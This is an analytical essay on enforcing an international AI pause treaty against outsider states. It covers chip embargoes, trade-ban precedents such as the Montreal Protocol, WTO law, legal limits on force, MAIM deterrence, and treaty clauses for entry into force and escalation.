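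### How much China can make for itself

China is the main exception, because it can make AI chips without Nvidia, TSMC or ASML's best machines. Huawei aims to produce about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026 and expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. SMIC manufactures the 950PR with older lithography and gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC, according to *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

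Huawei still produces little computing power compared with Nvidia. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia this year, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecast 4% even on generous assumptions. Feith, writing for the conservative Hudson Institute, cites an IFP estimate of 1–2%, but that compares Huawei with all American production. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch doesn't expect Chinese factories to produce enough to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

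An embargo that keeps Chinese chipmakers far behind Nvidia wouldn't necessarily keep China below a treaty's limits, because even a small share of the market can be a lot of computation. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Inc. Russia. Epoch puts the Ascend 950 at roughly half the performance of an H100. If all 160,000 worked on one training run at 40% of their peak speed, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks, a hundred times the MIRI draft's cap. This would be hard in practice, and Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train their models on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones mostly to run them.

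Critics also argue that embargoes create the industries they are meant to prevent. The Australian Institute of International Affairs article points out that SMIC was making advanced chips for a Huawei phone within a year of tighter American controls, and concludes that the leverage behind nuclear agreements doesn't carry over to AI. This is partly right. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips has fallen to zero, by its chief executive's account, and Huawei has taken over many of its customers. But Huawei can't meet their demand and has raised the price of one chip by 60%. The controls have probably deprived China of years of computing power, even though they didn't stop it from making chips.

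### The trade ban in the ozone treaty

The best precedent for using trade to bring states into a treaty is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. From 1990, parties couldn't import these chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they couldn't export to them either. They also stopped importing some products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, from non-parties. They considered banning imports of products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics, but decided this was impractical.

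Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and production of the chemicals has fallen by about 99%. South Korea, an exporter of cars and appliances, joined in 1992, and analysts often cite it as an example of the trade rules at work.

The economist Scott Barrett explained in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) why trade restrictions on non-members can work. Normally a state can free-ride on a treaty, and the temptation to do so grows as more states join. A trade ban can reverse this, because an outsider loses more trade as more states join.

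A simplified version of his argument shows where the balance tips. Suppose a country gains *V* a year from foreign trade in the restricted goods, that parties account for a share *p* of that trade, and that membership costs *c* a year. If parties and non-parties can't trade with each other, the country keeps *pV* − *c* by joining and (1 − *p*)*V* by staying out. Joining is better when

*p* > 1/2 + *c* / 2*V*

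If membership costs a fifth of what the trade is worth, the country should join once parties account for more than 60% of the trade. Below that share, each new member loses by joining, which is one reason the Protocol didn't take effect until states with two thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

The threat of a trade ban was also credible because the parties had their own reasons to enforce it. Without a ban, CFC factories could have moved to non-parties and sold their products back to the parties. Members of an AI pause would have an even stronger reason to enforce a ban, since chips sold to a non-member could help build the AI systems they fear.

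Chips should also be past the tipping point from the first day, because *p* would be close to 1 if the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands all took part. The difficulty is *c*. American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit their country greatly even if it acted alone, and companies soon had substitutes to sell. A country that leads in AI, by contrast, would have to give up what may be its most valuable industry, and there is no substitute for more capable AI.

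The Montreal Protocol used trade bans against countries that stayed out, but China and India joined only after the parties created a fund in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got ten more years to phase out the main chemicals.

### Chemicals and nuclear fuel

The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade according to how dangerous a chemical is. Parties can't transfer the worst agents to non-parties. Since 2000 they also can't trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties. These include thiodiglycol, which is used to make both mustard gas and some inks. For the more common Schedule 3 chemicals, an exporter only needs a certificate from the non-party's government about how the buyer will use them.

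These rules helped bring in the United States. Its chemical industry lobbied for the convention, warning that it could lose up to about $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997, five days before it took effect. But Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have still not joined. They lose little trade by staying out, and at least the first three have military reasons to do so.

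Nuclear trade is a less encouraging precedent. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on limits for nuclear exports. From 1992, its members would generally supply reactors and fuel to a country outside the five recognised nuclear powers only if it opened all its nuclear facilities to inspection. India refused, and by 2008 its reactors were running at about half capacity because of a uranium shortage.

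In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its export restrictions. India agreed to let inspectors into its civilian reactors and to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, but it kept its weapons, didn't open its military facilities to inspectors and never signed the NPT. Imported fuel brought its reactors to about 80% of capacity within a few years. China has since built more reactors in Pakistan, which hasn't signed the NPT either and has no exemption.

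India got most of the trade benefits of membership without joining because it was a large market and the United States wanted it as a partner. An oil-rich state with money for data centres could try the same approach to get AI chips. The sale would face a presumption of denial rather than a ban, so the technical body could authorise it under Article VI unless either council member vetoed it. The state would have fewer governments to persuade than India did, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group needed the agreement of all 45 members, including sceptics such as Austria and Ireland.

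### What members would get

The MIRI team wants to offer members computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, along with technical help for poorer countries. It also expects rich founding members to pay for most of the early monitoring. Plan A goes further and promises a share of the wealth from AI.

Access to computing power is a good inducement because it costs the coalition little and can be withdrawn from a country that leaves. Access to models is a weaker inducement because anyone can already download and run a good open-weight model, and the models offered to members wouldn't improve much during a pause. A shared fund would probably matter more to a country like Brazil, as it did to India and China in the ozone case, but Article VI doesn't create one.

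Scher and colleagues also mention security as a benefit of joining. The United States used its protection this way in the 1970s, when it told South Korea that a nuclear weapons programme would endanger their alliance. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975. But in 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States, and Russia invaded it in 2014. A government that remembers this may want troops or a formal alliance before it gives up a technology that could help defend it.

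### Researchers who move

Article VI keeps chips from crossing the border, but researchers can still take their knowledge of training methods abroad. The optimiser researcher could move to a non-party state, test her method legally on a few chips and publish it. The MIRI team proposes making people who do banned research liable to arrest even if they have moved to such a state.

A government can usually make it a crime for its own citizens to do something abroad, but it can't arrest them until they return or another country hands them over. It has less authority over foreigners. Many researchers in American laboratories are citizens of other countries, and if one went home to a country that had not joined, the United States could not arrest her unless she travelled.

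Governments could also stop researchers from leaving. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified and China has signed but not ratified, protects everyone's right to leave any country. It permits exceptions for national security if they are necessary and proportionate. A temporary restriction on a few hundred people with detailed knowledge of frontier training might qualify, but a restriction on every machine-learning graduate almost certainly wouldn't.

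Paying researchers to stay would be easier to defend. The MIRI team wants the coalition to fund jobs in safer research, which would also make former AI developers more expensive for a haven to hire. Paying all of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at leading companies $500,000 each would cost the coalition $2.5 billion a year, or about 6% of TSMC's sales in the second quarter of 2026. A rich haven could outbid the coalition for the best hundred, so the payments would be more likely to keep the many researchers who would rather not move than those determined to continue their current work.

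### Whether trade law allows it

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally require a member to treat all other members alike, and they forbid most export bans. Selling chips to parties and refusing them to non-parties would break both rules unless an exception applied.

One exception to WTO rules lets a government take steps it considers necessary for its security in a war or "other emergency in international relations". In 2019, a WTO panel accepted Russia's use of this exception against Ukraine, but held that panels can check whether an emergency exists. In 2022, another panel found no such emergency to justify American tariffs on steel and aluminium. A coalition would have to argue that a country's access to AI chips created an emergency, which is harder when that country has done nothing threatening.

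Another exception covers measures to protect human life, provided they don't discriminate unfairly. In 1998 the United States lost a WTO case over its ban on shrimp from countries whose fishing boats didn't protect sea turtles, partly because it had negotiated seriously with some exporters and not others. It then offered talks to the rest and accepted other ways of protecting turtles, and it won in 2001. An AI coalition would be legally safer if it invited every state to join on similar terms and sold chips to outsiders with equivalent controls.

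A clause in the Montreal Protocol lets a non-party trade like a party if the parties agree that it is following the rules. Article VI has no such clause. No government ever challenged the Protocol's trade bans at the WTO. The MIRI team's proposed import bans on outsiders' AI services would fall under a separate WTO agreement on services, which has similar exceptions.

Losing a WTO case might not matter much in practice. The WTO's appeals body hasn't functioned since December 2019, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the case unresolved, as the United States did with the steel ruling. But a coalition that wants nearly every country to join has reasons to look fair even if no court can force it to comply.

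### Who would feel the pressure

These rules would put the most pressure on countries that import their chips and have no frontier developer, as is true of most countries. Brazil, for example, would gain little by staying out. For such a country, *V* in the formula above is large, *p* is close to 1, and *c* is mostly the cost of inspections and the annoyance of obeying rules made in Washington and Beijing.

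A country that already hosts many chips, such as the United Arab Emirates, would feel the pressure more slowly. If a fifth of its chips failed or became obsolete each year, about half would still be useful after three years, whereas the country might need to be stopped within months. Parties would have more immediate leverage over the American companies that own or operate many of these data centres, unless the host government seized the facilities. Since the country built the data centres to make money, the better inducement is probably to let it keep them and replace old chips in return for monitoring.

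An embargo would do little to stop small experiments in a haven, since a few dozen smuggled chips might be enough to run them. The haven's government might also be hard to tempt with computing power if it profited from letting researchers avoid the rules. The coalition would do better to concentrate on the researchers the haven hoped to attract.

Taiwan would want to take part, but Article VI could unintentionally penalise it. If Taiwan isn't a party, the article's presumption of denial applies to ASML's sales to TSMC. Treating Taiwan as part of China would avoid this, but Taipei would refuse. Any arrangement modelled on Taiwan's nuclear inspections would therefore also have to cover trade. A simple solution would be a clause like the Montreal Protocol's, which allows trade with non-parties that are found to comply with its rules.

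China would lose little from an embargo because American export controls already impose much of one. For China, Article VI would work mainly as a reward for joining, since members could buy monitored Nvidia chips with a presumption of approval. China still couldn't buy ASML's best machines without American consent, so it would depend on chips that it can't make and might lose if relations broke down. Chinese leaders who have spent years trying to escape such dependence might prefer Huawei's inferior chips.

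The formula also shows why a country that makes its own chips is hard to pressure. If *V* is less than *c*, the right-hand side is greater than 1, so the country is better off staying out even if every other country has joined. As Huawei's output grows, China's *V* shrinks, while *c* stays high because China would be giving up its own frontier development. If China stayed out, it could also sell chips to other outsiders, which would lower *p* for them, though for now it has few to spare.

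The United States is the hardest case. If it refused to join, the coalition would lose Nvidia, Micron and many of the toolmakers that chip factories depend on, and would have very little to withhold. Washington could even offer chips to other countries that stayed out.

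## Sanctions, sabotage and force against a non-party

An embargo on chips would be slow to stop a state that makes its own or already has plenty. The parties would then have to decide whether to punish that state, sabotage its data centres or bomb them, even though it never joined the agreement and so would not have broken it.

### What the law permits without consent

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without that state's consent. An outsider must accept an obligation expressly and in writing (Article 35). If the parties offer it a benefit, such as access to chips on certain conditions, it is presumed to agree unless it objects (Article 36). Once an outsider has accepted an obligation, the parties normally can't change it without that state's consent (Article 37). A state that had agreed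 in writing to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore ignore a later cut, unless it had also accepted future cuts.

Article 38 leaves a slower way to bind outsiders. A treaty's rule can become custom, which applies to them too, if nearly all states follow it and come to regard it as law. But in 1969 the International Court of Justice held that the states following the rule must include those whose interests it especially affects. A country with its own frontier developer is clearly one of these, so its refusal would count against the rule becoming custom. Even if the rule did become custom, a state that had objected from the beginning could usually stay exempt.

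The UN Security Council can act much faster. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, once it finds a threat to the peace, it can order sanctions or authorise force, and its orders bind every member state. Each decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or Britain. With the United States and China on the same side, an AI coalition would have a better chance than most of winning the Council's approval. But Russia could veto measures against itself or an ally, and if the United States or China were the outsider, it could veto any measure against itself.

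The UN Security Council can make rules that bind every state. In 2004 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which ordered all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. Some governments complained that fifteen countries were legislating for the whole world. A similar resolution could require every state to stop private companies from training AI models above a cap. That would cover most frontier developers, but not a government's own project. The Council could order a particular government to stop, but North Korea ignored the Council's 2006 order to give up its nuclear weapons.

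Without the Security Council's authorisation, a state that wants to use force has to claim self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs", and governments have argued for decades about how early the right begins. Some lawyers read the words literally. Others accept force against an imminent attack and cite the American Secretary of State Daniel Webster, who wrote after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in 1837 that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In 2002 the Bush administration argued that modern weapons justified acting earlier. A UN panel rejected that view in 2004 and said that a state that fears a more distant threat should take its evidence to the Security Council.

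Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that whether an attack is imminent should also depend on whether a state is about to lose its last chance to act. He was writing about terrorists, but this is probably the best legal argument for striking a superintelligence project, since nobody may be able to intervene after it succeeds. But training a model isn't an armed attack. A government that loses control of its AI hasn't deliberately attacked anyone, and one that keeps control may not plan to attack.

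Sanctions are usually legal, because a state may stop trading with another unless it has promised to trade. Sabotage is harder to justify. International law lets a state break some of its obligations towards another that has wronged it, but a non-party that trains a large model has not breached a treaty it never signed.

### Protective action under the MIRI draft

Article XI of the MIRI draft deals with disputes between parties. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective action. This procedure can't be used against a non-party, so Article XII matters more for a state that stays out.

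Article XII lets any party act against a state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, if there is "credible evidence" that the target is developing superintelligence or imminently intends to. The party doesn't need the council's permission. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the party must first try milder steps such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. After that, it may use cyberattacks, seize chips, or destroy hardware and the facilities that directly support the project.

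The required evidence could be quite easy to find. The draft presumes that unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, and a non-party's training would always be unauthorised. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the cap. If the presumption applies to non-parties, a country that trained an equivalent of this 2025 model for its own schools could meet the test. The proportionality requirement should still protect it from bombing, but the party that wants to act makes the first judgement.

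Article XII also limits what an attacker may do. The attacker must keep harm to civilians low "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", and may not annex territory, take resources or change the government. At the start, or as soon as security permits, it must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. It must stop when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, when the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the relevant assets, or when the attacker decides the threat has passed.

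The Executive Council reviews every action afterwards, but the United States or China could block a finding against itself, as with other violations. In the September 2025 version from *If Anyone Builds It*, the council could outvote a superpower, and it reports to a conference of all the parties. Neither version requires an outside judge to check the evidence before a strike.

The parties also promise not to treat a "measured" protective action as aggression, and not to retaliate with force or sanctions. Between parties, this could keep a limited strike from becoming a war, although the target would probably deny that the strike was measured. A non-party has made no such promise, so it keeps its right of self-defence, and its allies may help it. The coalition can't give itself a right to attack outsiders, because obligations under the UN Charter override those in other treaties.

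Most arms treaties do not explicitly mention the possibility of force. Scher and colleagues defend doing so because they consider the threat essential to the agreement and think clear conditions make miscalculation and abuse less likely. The idea goes back at least to a 2023 article in *TIME* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who wrote that signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes a gradual escalation, from sanctions to cyberattacks to seizing or disabling hardware.

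### Deterrence without a treaty

States might threaten each other's AI projects even if they never signed anything. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that alone had superintelligence might be able to dominate every other state, and one that lost control of it might destroy them. Rivals would therefore watch each other's projects and sabotage any that came too close to superintelligence, and if every state expected this, none would try to build it.

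The threatened attacks would escalate in steps, each giving the other side a chance to stop. A state might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and eventually to missile strikes on data centres or power supplies. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest intervening when AI systems begin doing AI research entirely by themselves, because this could produce superintelligence quickly.

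The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still strike back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two situations in a formal model. A nuclear first strike with prize *V* breaks even when

*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* = 0, or *V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

Here *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can respond, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of attacking. If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile for a prize above about 12. At 10%, the prize must exceed 910. Submarines and hidden missiles keep *π* low, which makes waiting safe. Waiting is dangerous in the paper's AI race because the loser cannot strike back once the winner has built a controllable system, and the loser also suffers if the winner loses control.

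Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. MAIM works by disrupting a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't need a surviving arsenal or even proof of who carried out the sabotage. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

### Objections to MAIM

Critics doubt that a government would know when to act. David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that automated research is a very late point to intervene, and that developers will approach it gradually. A company can hand a little more of its research to its models every month without taking any single step that seems to justify an attack. A foreign government would also have to rely on spies to judge this, even though developers often can't predict what their own next model will be able to do.

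Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts, automated research takes months or years to reach superintelligence, and that a deterrent can be vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, but rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Early, mild sabotage could also show a rival where the limit is. This is a fair answer about ambiguity in general, but a blackout caused by a cyberattack is much easier to recognise than a gradual increase in automated research.

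MAIM's supporters also hope that threats will make rivals accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could threaten targets unrelated to AI instead, but this would look like blackmail and be more likely to start a war.

Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it. Engineers track a training run closely and can return to an earlier copy if someone corrupts the run. Abecassis says that in the war games he has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotage each other and both continue more slowly. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state which gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed, so a state threatened with sabotage might as well try to continue.

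Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a determined rival. Hiding and protecting data centres takes money and time that could have gone into research, and a state that does so reveals its intentions. They think few states would continue as attacks grew. They also think frontier projects are easy to damage, because the data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily and the companies have poor security.

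Better security would weaken this argument, and companies have good reasons to improve theirs, since anyone who steals a model's weights gets the benefit of the training without paying for it. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if cyberattacks and covert sabotage stop working, missiles will be the only option left, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes the awkward implication that anyone who wants MAIM to work should build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and shouldn't give them the strongest possible cyber defences.

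Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also estimates how likely the whole scheme is to work, taking the United States as the leader.

| Step | Delaney's probability |
| --- | --- |
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |
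| All three | about 25% |

These are personal judgements, and Delaney multiplies them as if they were largely independent. The steps probably affect one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects America to fight. The estimate is still informative about the MIRI draft, which relies on the same kind of threat against outsiders. A coalition would have some advantages over a lone rival, including control of the chip supply and a published limit far below automated research. Abecassis recommends this sort of early limit, on chips or large data centres, because others can monitor it.

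### What coercion did to nuclear programmes

The Technical Governance Team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how to treat countries that pursue forbidden technology. Neither example is very encouraging, and Iraq is a mixed case.

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter. The raid removed one possible source of plutonium, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists, found that it also led Saddam Hussein to commit far more people and money to a secret weapons programme. In the 1991 Gulf War, allied bombers missed much of that programme because their planners didn't know where it was.

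Inspectors found Iraq's secret nuclear programme after the 1991 Gulf War. The UN Security Council had made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire and kept heavy sanctions in place, and UN teams destroyed equipment that the bombers had missed. American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and never restarted it. This is probably the greatest success of coercion against a nuclear programme, but it followed a lost war, and the sanctions caused great hardship for ordinary Iraqis. Force can also interfere with inspection. The inspectors left before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in December 1998, and none returned for almost four years.

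Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, made Iranian centrifuges spin at damaging speeds. Abecassis notes that it probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. Iran replaced the broken ones and continued enriching uranium. A similar American attempt against North Korea reportedly failed because nobody could get the software into its isolated network.

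Sanctions on Iran achieved more once governments offered to lift them. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran got rid of about 98% of its enriched uranium. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium further than it ever had.

In June 2025, Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in nine days later. The strikes severely damaged buildings and machines. A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon estimated in July that the delay was up to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could begin enriching uranium again within months. After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with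 the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

North Korea withstood even harsher sanctions. It tested six nuclear devices between 2006 and 2017, and it kept its weapons even after China's imports from it fell by nearly 90% in 2018. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. The regime has also found other income. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from one exchange in February 2025.

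An attack on AI hardware might have a longer-lasting effect than an attack on centrifuges. Iran could build new centrifuges, but an embargo would keep most countries from replacing their chips. A strike wouldn't destroy what researchers had learned, though, and somebody could store a trained model's weights in another country beforehand.

### A small state and a nuclear-armed one

Suppose a small country without nuclear weapons refuses to join the pause and fills a data centre with 100,000 chips. The building would be easy to find, and destroying its power supply might shut it down for months. Before attacking, the coalition could cut off spare parts and software, freeze the owners' money, threaten the country's other trade and press any American companies that owned the chips. Force would be practical but probably unnecessary, unless the government had already seized the chips and was training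 something dangerous.

If the country is a haven for researchers with a few dozen chips, there may be nothing useful to bomb, because the researcher with the new optimiser can run her tests on a machine in an office. Delaney includes assassinating AI researchers among the things a frightened state might do, and Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. Article XII's examples of protective action cover hardware and facilities, not people, but the list isn't exhaustive. Adding an explicit ban on killing researchers would be sensible, and would make them less afraid to contact the coalition.

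Small countries can also be dangerous to attack. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor, years before the country tested a bomb. American commanders estimated that a war could cause more than half a million military casualties in its first ninety days, mostly South Korean. The United States negotiated instead and got a freeze on plutonium production that lasted about eight years.

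Force looks much worse against a nuclear-armed state. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. But they think either might risk war if the rival seemed close to a decisive advantage, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. This would be most likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast.

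A simple calculation shows what such a decision depends on. Let *p* be the chance that the outsider's project kills everyone, *d* the share of that risk a strike removes, *n* the chance that the strike leads to nuclear war, and *h* how bad that war would be compared with extinction. A government that cared only about these dangers would strike if

*pd* > *nh*

The numbers below are invented, and *h* is 0.5 throughout.

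| Situation | *p* | *d* | *n* | Harm avoided (*pd*) | Harm risked (*nh*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small state | 10% | 0.2 | 1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Nuclear-armed state | 10% | 0.2 | 20% | 2% | 10% |
| Nuclear-armed state, much greater fear of AI | 90% | 0.2 | 20% | 18% | 10% |
| The same, but the strike only causes a short delay | 90% | 0.02 | 20% | 1.8% | 10% |

Even someone who is almost certain that superintelligence would kill everyone shouldn't favour a strike that only delays it briefly. The delay has to give people time to do something useful, such as persuading the target to join the pause or learning how to control the technology. Past strikes on nuclear programmes suggest that a strike alone often gains months or a few years.

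### Could the threat start a war?

MIRI argues for keeping force available because governments would act anyway once they understood the danger. Scher and colleagues expect leaders who understand it to support limited military action if diplomacy fails. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly defend MAIM by arguing that the race creates the risk of war, and that agreed steps and inspections reduce that risk. They regard seeking total dominance through superintelligence as the aggressive act, and sabotage as a form of self-defence.

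Whether states would go to war over AI depends heavily on what their leaders believe about it. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the prospect of AI as capable as humans could tempt states into war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, summarises the answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI, and sees a dilemma in deciding how much to tell policymakers. Rendall and colleagues observe that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to fight over it. A pause requires leaders to take the danger seriously, but if they do while an important state remains outside the agreement, war becomes more likely.

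The threat of force could also encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. A non-party that expected an attack would have reason to hide its chips, speed up its work or seek protection from a nuclear power. It might also fear the coalition, whose leaders would control most of the world's AI hardware and claim a right to bomb outsiders. The UN Charter prohibits threatening force as well as using it, so if a strike would be illegal, threatening one would be illegal too.

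Other proposals try to reduce the fear behind such conflicts. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could lower the risk of a preventive war by showing that it isn't building systems that would let it easily overpower its rivals. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* would replace threats with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. An AI coalition could adopt part of this approach by letting outsiders verify that its members are obeying their own limits. That would give a government that mainly feared domination less reason to continue its AI research, though a hostile one might continue anyway.

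Article XII could also separate sabotage from bombing more clearly. It could let a party act alone only against an immediate danger, and otherwise require independent experts to examine the evidence before anyone uses military force. The parties could agree to consult before any physical attack on a nuclear-armed state, since all of them would share the consequences of a nuclear war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a system based on threats of sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. Consultation would take time, and governments that couldn't see the project clearly would be tempted to strike before the consultation ended.

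## Treaty clauses for starting, leaving and lifting the pause

A government that sees an outsider pulling ahead can respond without attacking it. It could refuse to start the pause until the outsider joins, train larger models itself, or leave the treaty. The treaty can set out when a party may do each of these in advance, while governments are still fairly calm.

### Who must join before the pause begins

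The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. These states had nuclear research or power reactors during the negotiations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. Thirty years later, the treaty still isn't in force because nine of the 44 are not among its 179 parties, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed. Russia ratified, then revoked its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the American position, as the Arms Control Association puts it.

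Each of the 44 states can therefore stop the treaty from taking effect, and each hold-out gives the others an excuse to stay out. The treaty has still done some good. Of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, fewer than 12 took place in the past three decades, and most of the treaty's monitoring stations are already working. But nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect, and in late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing. An AI pause stuck at this stage would be worse off, because a secret training run produces no seismic signal to detect.

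The Montreal Protocol needed only eleven ratifications to take effect, from states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. It took effect in January 1989, while China and India were still outside. Their absence was tolerable because every tonne the members cut helped the ozone layer, whatever other states did. A pause on superintelligence is less able to tolerate states staying out, since one project outside it might be enough to cause the disaster.

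If participation were measured by computing power and each AI chip counted towards its owner's country, the United States could meet a two-thirds threshold alone, because American companies own so many of the world's AI chips. Other countries could not meet it without the United States. Even a 90% threshold could let the pause begin without China.

A pause treaty probably has to name the United States and China as necessary members, which gives each a veto. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow them. For those states, the treaty could set a threshold, such as a share of the world's chip production.

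The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which banned nuclear weapons in Latin America in 1967, is a model for starting earlier. It set demanding conditions for taking effect but let each state waive them for itself. Under a similar clause, willing states could start registering chips and inspecting one another's data centres while they waited for the last superpower to join, and postpone the burdensome limits. Scher and colleagues describe a similar sequence, which they call hypothetical. The United States and China would first exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and warn each other of large training runs. They would test inspection methods before accepting any cap.

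### When an outsider exceeds the limits

An escalator clause lets parties exceed their limits if an outsider builds more than those limits allow. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 included one. It limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan, but France and Italy didn't accept those limits. If one of the three thought an outsider's new ships materially affected its security, it could increase its own fleet after telling the other two by how much and why. The other two could then make proportionate increases.

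Britain invoked the clause in July 1936 because Germany was building a navy, Time reported. This let Britain keep an extra 40,000 tons of old destroyers in service. Japan wanted part of its matching increase to be in submarines, but the Americans objected. When the treaty expired at the end of the year, Japan invoked the clause to keep 15,000 tons of old submarines, according to Papers Past's *Naval Freedom*. Germany's shipbuilding had given Japan grounds for a larger submarine fleet in the Pacific.

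Japan had already walked out of the talks on a successor treaty, which the United States, Britain and France signed in 1936. The treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. Under the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the earlier Washington treaty hadn't accepted 14 inches by April 1937. Japan didn't, so the limit rose, but only to a figure known in advance. A separate escalator clause, Article 25, applied if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits. A party could then notify the others, consult them for three months, and exceed the limits as far as it thought its security required.

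Early in 1938, the three governments heard rumours that Japan was building bigger battleships and asked Japan, which refused to tell them. The American Secretary of State, Hull (1938), admitted in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a ship above the limits. He still wanted to invoke the clause because Japan's secrecy affected American security, and he didn't want a new upper limit. The United States gave formal notice around the beginning of April, according to Papers Past's *Naval Force*. France said it would not exceed 35,000 tons unless another European power did. Japanese naval circles said Japan would have to build bigger ships if the Americans did, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*. In June the three parties agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons.

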